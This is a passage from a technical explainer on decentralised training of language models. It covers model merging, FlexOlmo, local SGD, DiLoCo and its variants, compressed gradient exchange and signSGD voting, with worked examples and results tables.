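Mixing outputs did worse here than training one ordinary model, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. The combined network did best, but beat the jointly trained mixture-of-experts by only 0.6 points. Its main advantage is that the specialists can train on separate machines and process twice as much text for the same compute.

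Joint training is the obstacle for owners who are far apart, because it needs a synchronised cluster and everyone's data in one place. It used 23 per cent of the compute spent after the seed model was trained. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that freezing the experts during this stage made almost no difference to the scores. The experts had already learned their subjects, and the stage mostly trained the router and repaired the averaged layers.

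### Keeping the data with its owners

FlexOlmo needs no joint training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) developed it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, for organisations such as hospitals that may not share their data. Its main idea is to make the specialists compatible while they train.

Each owner downloads a public model and gives every layer two experts, both copies of the public feed-forward block. The owner freezes one copy and all the attention layers, and trains the other copy on private data. Because every new expert learns to work beside the same frozen public one, the experts also fit together later. (When owners trained without this anchor, the merged model's average score fell to 38.8, hardly above the public model's 36.9.)

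The router is merged in a similar way. It is a table with one row of numbers per expert, and each owner trains only the row for its own expert. Merging stacks the rows and places the experts side by side. Because the owners never see how their experts compare with one another, each row also includes a small penalty that keeps its expert from being chosen too readily. Anyone can later withdraw a dataset by deleting its expert and its row.

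In the full test, the public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, which took 512 H100 GPUs three days. Each specialist then trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged network had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, and used about 20 billion of them for each token. By subtraction, each owner contributes a little over 4 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these would take only about 20 minutes to send over the 60 Mbps home line from earlier.

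Shi and colleagues made the most informative comparison with a smaller version that had four experts:

- FlexOlmo averaged 46.7 as merged and 47.8 after an optional adjustment of the router on public text that resembled the private data.
- An ordinary mixture-of-experts with free access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same training compute, which was enough to see half the data.
- The same unrestricted model scored 51.5 when it had twice the compute and saw all the data.

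The owners gave up some quality by keeping their data separate, but for a fixed compute budget there was no loss of quality. The 41 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract is measured against a much weaker baseline, a public model that was trained on none of the private data and scored only 8.1 on maths.

### Results from 2026

Recent work applies the same ideas to the late stages of training, when developers add skills to a finished model. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) trained four specialists from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, one each for maths, code, tool use and safety. They joined the specialists into a mixture-of-experts and then trained only the router, on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples.

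The combined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories, compared with 31.3 for the starting model and 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX. A single model retrained on everything averaged 50.5. Almost all of its lead over the combined model came from code, where it scored 59.6 compared with 49.9.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing all the shared layers did not work here. A tool-use specialist has to learn new special tokens, and it scored 20.3 on tool use when the layers that read and write tokens were frozen, compared with 46.4 when those layers could change. Morrison and colleagues therefore let the shared layers change in the later stages of training and averaged them at the end.

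Their experiments also include a clear case of averaging failing. When the specialists had only been fine-tuned, a plain average of their parameters scored 36.9. When they had also gone through a longer stage of training on specialised text, the average scored 6.5 and the model was practically useless. The specialists had all started from the same fully trained model, but their parameters had moved too far apart.

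Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, tests when specialists are worth combining at all. He leaves them whole and trains a router to weight their outputs. With 410-million-parameter specialists in code, science and fiction, the combination had a loss of 2.218, while one model trained on all three subjects had 2.229. A plain average of the specialists' parameters had 2.486, worse than the best specialist alone. From six experiments he derives a rule:

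gain = 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

Divergence is the percentage by which the specialists improve on the seed model in their own subjects, and gain is the percentage by which the combined model beats the best specialist. Under the rule relating the two, specialists that have improved by less than about 3.3 per cent are not worth combining. The rule is rough. It predicts a gain of about 10 per cent for the 410-million-parameter models and 4.4 per cent for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the measured gains were 7.7 and 6.5 per cent.

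His specialists in the smaller experiments also trained on only about 8 million tokens each, so the results provide little evidence about long separate training runs. A larger single model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than the combination of smaller ones, which has to run every specialist for every token.

Large developers also train specialist models separately, though usually inside one organisation. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), Cohere merged specialists to make its Command A model, while DeepSeek had the specialists for V3.2 generate text and trained one model on it. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a smaller company-run model made from three separate reinforcement-learning runs. Its developers merged the parameters and tried many combinations to choose how much weight to give each run. Developers use these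 methods for the last part of training, after a central cluster has done the rest.

### What the specialists miss

Models lose general knowledge when they are trained as specialists. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' experiment, the seed model answered 58.5 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge quiz correctly, compared with 37.1 per cent for the maths specialist and 29.9 per cent for the code specialist trained from it. Keeping the seed as one of the experts in the combined model limits this loss, since the router can send general questions to it.

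A router cannot make up for what specialists miss by training separately. Maths training raised the score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0 per cent, so the subjects overlap. But the code specialist was not trained on the maths text, and its score on school maths problems fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per cent. When one model is trained on both subjects, each can improve the other throughout training. Specialists can get this benefit only from their common seed or from joint training afterwards.

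The seed is also where much of the compute goes. The table shows how much each method left to a central machine.

| Method | Shared training first | Central work afterwards | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Branch-Train-Merge | Half the updates in the main comparison | Estimating weights for the mixture | 8 specialists of 1.3 billion parameters, or 64 smaller ones |
| Gururangan and colleagues, c-BTM | A finished OPT model | None, but someone must first sort the text | 128 specialists of 1.3 billion; fewer of 6.7 billion |
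| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, Branch-Train-MiX | 2 trillion tokens, 79% of the total | Joint training on 80 billion tokens of pooled data | 4 experts from 7-billion-parameter models |
| Shi and colleagues, FlexOlmo | 1 trillion tokens, about 71% of the total | Stacking the parts; optional router training | 8 experts, 37 billion parameters in total |
| Morrison and colleagues | A finished 7-billion-parameter chat model | Router training on a sample from every domain | 5 experts from 7-billion-parameter models |

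In another test, Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a model that had already trained on more than 4 trillion tokens. The separate training used 100 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the total.

Li and colleagues varied the seed's share of the compute while holding the total budget constant. Mixing outputs worked best with 40 to 60 per cent of the compute in the seed, but 10 per cent was enough to beat a single model. Parameter averaging worked best with around 60 to 70 per cent. If a small share also suffices for much larger models, most of the training could happen on separate machines. None of these studies tested that, and none of the specialists came from a seed with more than about 7 billion parameters.

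A group can also download an open model as the seed instead of training one, as most of these researchers did, and use all its compute to train specialists. This makes the methods useful to people with scattered hardware, but what they can build depends heavily on how good the available open models are.

Merging more than once can reduce the isolation. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) uses the merged model as the starting point for another round of separate training, and in later rounds each branch trains on a mixture of subjects. The paper reports that the total training cost stays close to that of a single run. Repeated merging lets the workers learn from one another between rounds, but they need a connection for every merge.

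## Synchronising every few hundred steps

Workers that merge their models every few hundred steps keep them similar, so they can train a single model together for the whole run, starting from random parameters. They don't need a seed model or separate subjects. The connection between workers has to work throughout, but it can be hundreds of times slower than ordinary data parallelism requires.

### Local SGD and federated averaging

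The simplest method of this kind is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most basic optimiser, multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. In local SGD, every worker starts from the same parameters θ and takes H such steps alone. The workers then average their parameters and start again from the average.

With H = 1, local SGD is the same as ordinary data parallelism. If worker i computes the gradient g_i and the learning rate is η, then

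average of (θ − ηg_i) = θ − η × (average of g_i)

so the workers can average either their gradients before the step or their parameters after it. The two methods differ only from the second step on, when each worker computes its gradient at its own parameters.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, used this identity to derive federated averaging. They worked at Google and wanted to train models on phones without collecting the users' data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data for a while and sends it back. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to phones with more data. Federated averaging took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronising at every step.

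As with finished models, averaging works only if the workers start from common parameters, so each round begins from the same model. McMahan and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. (Li and colleagues' specialists also shared their random starting parameters, but they trained alone for much longer.)

Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that, on convex problems, a run of T steps can converge at the same rate with up to √T times fewer exchanges than synchronising at every step. For 90,000 steps that is a factor of about 300, ignoring constants. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose training is not a convex problem, and most earlier experiments with them synchronised at least every 20 steps. One large study of image classifiers concluded that local SGD has trouble at scale,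 because quality suffered even with 8 steps between exchanges.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, extended the interval between synchronisations to 500 steps for language models. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". The method changes local SGD in two ways. The workers use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which adapts the step size for each parameter using running averages of its recent gradients. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, replaces the plain average.

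One round works as follows, with θ as the shared parameters and M as the number of workers:

1. Every worker copies the shared model, so θ_i = θ.
2. Every worker takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own part of the data.
3. Every worker computes its outer gradient, Δ_i = θ − θ_i, which is where it started minus where it ended.
4. The workers average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
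5. The outer optimiser updates a running sum of past outer gradients, v ← μv + Δ, and then the shared model, θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv).
6. Every worker receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

Step 5 is Nesterov momentum, where η is the outer learning rate and μ is the momentum. Douillard and colleagues set η to 0.7 and μ to 0.9. The sum v starts at zero. If μ = 0 and η = 1, step 5 sets θ to the average of the workers' parameters. If there is also only one round, the method becomes the one-shot averaging of the previous section.

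An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one, but the workers exchange it only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about H. The workers don't exchange AdamW's running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising these too, which tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

### One round with a single parameter

Suppose the shared model has one parameter, equal to 1.0, and two workers end their inner steps at 0.8 and 0.6. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.7. In DiLoCo, the first round goes like this:

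- outer gradients: 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, with an average of 0.3
- running sum: v = 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3
- outer step: 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.399
- new parameter: 1.0 − 0.399 = 0.601

The shared model moves further than the workers did on average, and in this case ends almost exactly where the second worker did. (Ordinary momentum subtracts ηv instead of η(Δ + μv) and would give 0.79.)

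The effect grows over later rounds. If the average outer gradient is 0.3 again in the second round, the running sum rises to 0.57 and the outer step to about 0.57. If it stays at 0.3 indefinitely, the outer step approaches 2.1, seven times as far as the workers moved. If it instead switches between 0.3 and −0.3, the steps settle at about 0.31 in either direction. Momentum therefore speeds up movement much more when it continues in the same direction from round to round than when it reverses.

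### Why workers drift apart

Drift has two causes. One is noise. Each worker sees different batches of text, and the more steps it takes alone, the further random differences carry it from the others. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, give the known limit on the error of local SGD for convex problems where all workers draw on the same data. Two of its three terms are the same as for ordinary training with the same total number of steps N. The third comes from drift and is proportional to

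(σ²H / N²)^(1/3)

where σ² is the variance of the gradients. Going from 50 to 500 inner steps makes this term about 2.2 times larger. A longer run makes it smaller.

The other cause is that workers may have different data. Suppose one worker's data gives the loss 0.45x² and the other's gives 0.05(x − 1)². The combined loss is lowest at x = 0.1, and synchronising after every step with a learning rate of 1 leads to that point. But if each worker takes ten steps alone between synchronisations, the first ends up almost at 0 and the second most of the way to 1, and repeated averaging settles at 0.39. The outer optimiser can't correct this, because the two outer gradients cancel out at 0.39. Lowering the inner learning rate to 0.01 removes most of the error, and averaging after every ten steps then settles at 0.103. Training runs normally lower the learning rate towards the end, which brings the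 workers back together.

Training separately for longer (a larger H) also helps in one respect. Douillard and colleagues found that the workers' outer gradients then pointed in more similar directions, and suggest that this is because the noise of single steps averages out over hundreds of them.

It is less clear why the outer optimiser helps so much. According to Khaled and colleagues, its learning rate can make up for an inner learning rate that is too small, but not for one that is too large. They also prove, again for convex problems, that using Nesterov acceleration for the outer steps makes the error from drift fall faster with the number of rounds. They write that they knew of no earlier explanation. Reconciling the workers cannot be the whole explanation, because Douillard and colleagues also got a better model from DiLoCo with a single worker.

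*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports the benefit of momentum for models with 178 million parameters trained with H = 30. Momentum lowered the loss from 2.990 to 2.950 with 8 workers, and from 3.601 to 3.355 with 128 workers.

### The original experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then took 64,000 steps each, synchronising every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total. The table compares this with other ways of continuing from the same point. The training times in the table exclude communication.

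| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with a 500th of the communication, which is the result people usually quote. But the run in the last row got a better result from the same compute, though it took eight times as long. The model was also very small for the amount of text. Eight workers, each with batches of about half a million tokens, processed some 270 billion tokens. That is 1,800 per parameter, compared with a compute-optimal figure of about 20. Data parallelism combined the workers' batches into batches of 4 million tokens, which is probably far too large for such a small model and makes it a weak baseline here.

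The other experiments mostly tested how much disturbance the method tolerates:

- Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.
- Giving each worker text on different subjects made almost no difference to the final result.
- When each worker failed to send its outer gradient half the time, perplexity rose by at most 2.1 per cent.
- Starting from random parameters instead of the partly trained model cost about 0.1 points of perplexity.
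- Workers could join or leave during the run, and the result depended mainly on the total compute.

More workers brought little beyond eight. Sixty-four workers used eight times the compute of eight and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### OpenDiLoCo

Prime Intellect repeated the experiment before it organised INTELLECT-1, and published its code. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch and then scaled up to 1.1 billion parameters, always comparing DiLoCo with data parallelism at equal compute.

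| Model | Workers | Data parallelism | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 8 | 13.68 | 13.73 (H = 500) |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 4 | 10.52 | 10.76 (H = 125) |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 4 | 10.52 | 11.14 (H = 500) |

The small model's results agreed with the original, except that DiLoCo only matched data parallelism. With the larger model, DiLoCo's perplexity was 6 per cent worse than data parallelism's when workers synchronised every 500 steps. Jaghouar and colleagues think this was too infrequent for the amount of text, because the batches were four times larger than before and the run had half as many steps.

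They also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model across two continents. The four workers, with eight H100 GPUs each, were in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, and the connections between them carried 127 to 935 Mbps. The workers trained alone for about 67.5 minutes and then took 300 seconds to average their outer gradients. The all-reduce formula from the first section gives 277 seconds for the slowest connection at 16 bits per entry, so that connection probably determined how long the averaging took. Averaging took up 6.9 per cent of the total time, but would have taken up 97 per cent if the workers had done it after every step.

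The low figure depends on H = 500, the setting that gave the worse model. With H = 125, the same exchange would have used about 23 per cent of the time. Faster workers also had to wait for slower ones at the end of each round.

Jaghouar and colleagues have a more basic reservation about compute efficiency, because DiLoCo learns slowly at first. With eight workers it matched data parallelism after 88,000 steps, but a run of only 44,000 steps gave a significantly worse model than data parallelism, and four workers would have been a better choice at that length. Adding workers improves the final model but, unlike in data parallelism, does not speed up early training. The workshop version of *OpenDiLoCo* therefore concludes that the method is "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for data parallelism.

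### Better averaging

Each exchange in DiLoCo is a small merger of models, so techniques for merging finished models might improve it. Horoi and colleagues tried five of them in place of the plain average of outer gradients. Iso-C worked best. Two that drop some of the entries didn't help, and one made the model much worse and was also very slow.

Iso-C treats the averaged outer gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to their mean. Without this, a few strong directions dominate the update. Limiting only those directions gave a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for the full method, so it accounts for most of the gain. Horoi and colleagues call the combination of Iso-C and Nesterov momentum IsoLoCo. The table shows the loss of their 178-million-parameter models with H = 30. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.881.

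| Workers | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.911 | 2.864 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

Unlike in the original experiments, total compute stayed the same as the number of workers grew, so each worker got a smaller share of the batch. With 128 workers, each had just two passages of text per step, and some of the loss in the last row may come from these small batches rather than from poor averaging.

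IsoLoCo helps most when there are many workers, but its advantage shrinks when they synchronise less often. With 8 workers, the advantage fell from 0.061 at 30 inner steps to 0.017 at 240, the longest interval Horoi and colleagues tested. Workers on slow connections that need to run hundreds of steps between synchronisations may therefore gain little. With a one-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 0.029 at 8 workers and 30 steps.

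### Exchanging with one or two neighbours

An all-reduce requires every worker to take part, so one slow connection delays all the others. In some newer methods, each worker exchanges data with only one or two others, chosen at random each time. Information still reaches every worker after several rounds, but the replicas are no longer identical after each exchange.

In *NoLoCo*, Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025) pair the workers at random. Write θ_i for the parameters with which worker i began the round, and δ_i for its outer step. The update is

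δ_i ← αδ_i − β × (the pair's average outer gradient) − γ × (θ_i − the pair's average θ)

and worker i adds δ_i to its parameters. The first two terms are momentum and an ordinary outer step. The third pulls the two partners towards each other. The replicas spread out early in training and come back together as the inner learning rate falls, so at the end they are nearly the same model.

Kolehmainen and colleagues tested models with up to 6.8 billion parameters. The table gives perplexities on C4 with 16 replicas.

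| Parameters | Synchronised at every step | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 29.1 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| 1.3 billion (32 GPUs) | 18.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| 6.8 billion | 15.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

NoLoCo was usually a little better than DiLoCo, and both were clearly worse than full synchronisation. The comparison isn't quite even, because NoLoCo exchanged every 50 steps and DiLoCo every 100. In these runs NoLoCo also split each replica into pipeline stages and sent the intermediate results to a randomly chosen replica of the next stage. This mixes the replicas a little, but it needs traffic at every step, which is too much for workers on slow connections.

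On 32 GPUs with 100 Mbps connections, an average training step took 15.3 seconds with NoLoCo and 61.8 with DiLoCo when both methods exchanged every 100 steps. At the 50-step interval used in the quality tests, NoLoCo's lead would shrink from about fourfold to about twofold. The lead also depends on how the workers carry out the all-reduce. Kolehmainen and colleagues assume in their calculations that messages travel up and down a tree, which takes longer as the group grows. In a ring all-reduce, the traffic per worker hardly grows with the group, and exchanging with one partner instead cuts that traffic by at most about half.

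Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, describe a more general method, GASLoC. Each worker compares its starting parameters with the average of where it and its partners ended up, and applies its own outer optimiser to the difference. If everyone is everyone's partner, this is DiLoCo. With a 551-million-parameter model and H = 30, the losses were:

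| Workers | DiLoCo | Two partners | One partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| 16 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.81 |

Exchanging with fewer workers does almost no harm in a small group but noticeably more in a larger one, even though a global exchange is hardest to arrange in large groups.

The clearest benefit came when one worker had a poor connection. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated eight workers, seven with 1 Gbps connections and one with 100 Mbps. With DiLoCo, all the workers had to wait for the slow one at each exchange. With GASLoC using one partner, the slow worker took 15 inner steps per round instead of 30 and used the time saved for sending. The eight workers reached a given loss considerably sooner than with DiLoCo.

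## Sending less data and not waiting for slow workers

With DiLoCo, workers communicate rarely, but each message is still as large as the model, and every worker has to wait for the slowest one. Newer methods send smaller messages, spread them over time, and let training continue when some workers are late or missing.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation means rounding numbers so they take up fewer bits. Training software usually stores each entry of a gradient in 16 or 32 bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, sent outer gradients with only 4 bits per entry. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so the available sizes are powers of two. The workers convert the entries back to 32 bits before adding them up, which keeps the sum accurate. Models with up to a billion parameters performed no worse with this method.

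Four bits is close to the limit for simple rounding. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested lower precision on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16 bits, the loss was 0.09 per cent higher with 4 bits, 32 per cent higher with 2 bits and 83 per cent higher with 1 bit.

### Sending only the largest entries

Sparsification leaves most entries out of the message. In the usual version, top-k, a worker sends the k entries with the largest absolute values, and the others count as zero.

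The worker also has to send the position of each entry, which can take more space than the entry itself. If positions are numbered across a whole model of 512 million parameters, each one takes 29 bits. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, therefore cut each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 entries and pick the largest entries in each block. A position within a block needs at most 12 bits. When they sent about 3 per cent of the entries, their messages took less than 9 bits per entry sent, including 2 bits for the value.

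Top-k on its own harms training. Douillard and colleagues found that setting entries to zero gave clearly worse models than rounding them. This is partly because a parameter may need a small update in the same direction every round, and if its entry is never among the largest, the parameter never changes.

### Error feedback

Error feedback solves this by saving whatever a worker didn't send. Each worker keeps a buffer e, which starts at zero, and does three things with every new outer gradient Δ:

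1. It adds the outer gradient to the buffer: e ← βe + Δ.
2. It sends the k largest entries of e.
3. It subtracts what it sent from e.

Suppose a model has four parameters, a worker's outer gradient is (4, 3, −2, 1) in every round, and the worker may send only one number. With β = 1, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Buffer with the new outer gradient | Sent | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
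| 1 | (4, 3, −2, 1) | 4, for parameter 1 | (0, 3, −2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 6, −4, 2) | 6, for parameter 2 | (4, 0, −4, 2) |
| 3 | (8, 3, −6, 3) | 8, for parameter 1 | (0, 3, −6, 3) |
| 4 | (4, 6, −8, 4) | −8, for parameter 3 | (4, 6, 0, 4) |

The four outer gradients add up to (16, 12, −8, 4). The worker has sent (12, 6, −8, 0) and still holds the rest. Without error feedback, it would have sent (16, 0, 0, 0), and three of the four parameters would not have changed. The fourth parameter does not change until round 7, when the worker sends 7 for it.

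The buffer can also collect rounding errors if the worker subtracts the rounded value it sent instead of the exact one. β is usually a little below 1 so that old leftovers fade. With β = 0.95, an unsent entry shrinks by about half in 14 rounds.

### SparseLoCo and DeMo

Sarfi and colleagues introduced SparseLoCo, which combines all of this with DiLoCo's long intervals. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo works badly, with or without error feedback. The researchers suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that the workers sent, until those entries dominate the updates.

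SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. Each worker takes H inner steps, adds its outer gradient to its buffer, and sends the buffer's largest entries, rounded to 2 bits. All workers then average these messages, multiply the average by a learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared parameters.

The buffer can replace momentum because both are running sums of past outer gradients. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on models with 512 million parameters. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. In another version, each worker kept its own momentum and deleted the largest 25 per cent of the momentum's entries after every round, much as top-k clears entries from the buffer. That version's loss was 2.761, practically the same as DiLoCo's.

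Sending more entries can therefore make the loss worse, because a worker that sends everything empties its buffer and has nothing left to act as momentum. With 8 workers and H = 50, the loss was 2.97 when workers sent 0.78 per cent of the entries and 2.78 when they sent 12.5 per cent, but it rose again when they sent nearly all of them. The choice of entries also matters. With H = 15, the loss was 2.70 when workers sent the largest 3.12 per cent and 2.98 when they sent a random 3.12 per cent.

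DeMo, which Peng and colleagues published in 2024, compresses the data that workers exchange at every step. Each worker keeps a momentum buffer and uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite it as a mixture of waves, as JPEG does with images. The worker sends the strongest waves and keeps the rest for later. Workers using DeMo can't use an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW.

The table compares the methods on 512-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens with 8 workers. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo used H = 15. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

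| Method | Exchanges | Message size | Total per worker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

With 15 steps between exchanges, which is a short interval, SparseLoCo almost matched data parallelism while sending about 900 times less data. With 50 steps between exchanges, a 2-billion-parameter model and 16 workers, it had a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism. SparseLoCo was later used to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026).

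The totals also understate the traffic of the sparse methods, because they count only the messages that each worker writes. Sparse messages contain different entries, so workers can't simply add them up along the ring as in an ordinary all-reduce. In the simplest arrangement, every message goes to every worker, so the traffic grows with the size of the group. With 8 workers and 3.12 per cent of the entries, each worker sends about 120 MB per exchange, compared with about 900 MB for DiLoCo. The two would be equal at around 60 workers. A central server, or a ring that adds up overlapping entries, would reduce the problem.

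### Voting on the direction of each update

The most extreme form of rounding keeps only the sign. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), every worker sent one bit per parameter at every step, indicating plus or minus. A server counted the votes and sent back the majority sign, also as one bit per parameter. All workers then moved each parameter by the same small amount in the direction opposite to the majority sign.

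In an ensemble, finished models vote on answers. Here the workers vote only during training, on how to change the single model they share.

A sign leaves out the size of a gradient entry, so the majority vote can be wrong. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an entry that is 50 in one batch out of ten and −1 in the other nine. Its average is 4.1, so the parameter should go down, but a single worker votes to raise it 90 per cent of the time. Adding workers makes this worse, since three independent workers would reach the wrong majority 97 per cent of the time. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the method converges if the noise in each entry is symmetric with a single peak, which was roughly true of the image classifier they examined.

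Voting also limits the damage from faulty machines. In ordinary data parallelism, one worker that sends an infinite gradient ruins the model. Bernstein and colleagues prove that majority voting still converges if fewer than half of the workers scramble or reverse their gradients. The proof assumes that the way these workers distort a gradient doesn't depend on its value, so it covers broken machines better than clever attackers.

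On ImageNet, the method cut training time by 25 per cent with 15 machines but slightly reduced accuracy on new images. Its messages were 32 times smaller than with 32-bit gradients. That reduction isn't enough for home connections if the workers exchange messages at every step. In Epoch AI's example of training DeepSeek v3 over 60 Mbps lines, sending the data would take about 160 years instead of 5,000.

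### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo workers use their connections in bursts, as in the OpenDiLoCo run across two continents, and have to stop training for each exchange. A faster connection would shorten these pauses but would be unused most of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments, usually of three layers each, and synchronises them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the workers exchange the first after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second after steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but the peak is lower. In a 24-layer model with three-layer fragments, each message is an eighth as large.

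The workers also keep training while a fragment is on its way. A worker sends its outer gradient for the fragment and applies the shared update some steps later. By then its own copy of the fragment has changed, so it can average that copy with the updated one. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. They recommend at most 5 steps, because longer delays saved little more time.

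Between exchanges, the workers train all the layers. Freezing the layers that are not about to be synchronised makes merging easier, but wastes most of the computation. In one comparison, freezing them raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.21.

The main test used a model with one billion parameters, 250 billion tokens, H = 100 and 4-bit outer gradients:

| | Data parallelism | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
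| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Data exchanged | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Time with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Time at 1 Gbps | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |

Synchronising every 100 steps cuts the data a hundredfold, and the shorter numbers cut it by a further factor of four. Douillard and colleagues call the method a step towards a "distributed free lunch", but they used only two workers in these runs. That is an easy case, because drift gets worse as workers are added.

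In simulations, keeping the chips computing 95 per cent of the time with data parallelism required about 100, 200 and 300 Gbps of bandwidth for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, respectively. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbps at every size. Larger models have more data to send, but each training step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send it.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

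Streaming DiLoCo tolerates small differences in speed, but a worker that breaks down still stops the others. Breakdowns are routine in very large runs. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the need for workers to wait for one another. The workers, which Google calls learners, exchange fragments with a central synchroniser, or syncer:

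1. Each worker trains continuously on its own data. After every step it reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of workers, the quorum. In most of the experiments, one worker was enough.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more workers can take part. This is the grace window.
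4. The syncer collects the fragment from these workers and merges their changes, with more weight for workers that have processed more text.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all workers. Each worker overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives, without having stopped training.

Google divided its models into 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. Each exchange had to fit into the time of two steps. If a step takes 5 seconds, the exchange has 10 seconds. If gathering the quorum takes 1 second and the transfer takes 3, 6 seconds are left, and the grace window can use part of them.

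A worker's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step, both counted here in millions. A worker that takes 24 steps of one million tokens gets a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. A worker at half the speed takes 12 such steps and gets 12 × 1 = 12. A worker that loses half its chips and takes 24 steps with batches half as large gets 12 × 0.5 = 6. It has processed as much text as the slow worker, but its weight is lower because it spread that text over more steps.

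Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that outer gradients from different workers are almost at right angles to each other, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of 16 is only about a quarter as long as each of them. For most of the model, their merging rule therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines the two. With 16 workers, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. Iso-C, the best method in Horoi and colleagues' experiments, did worse than a plain average in these tests.

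A worker that has been away for a long time copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy worker before it rejoins, while the others continue training.

### Simulated failures and real models

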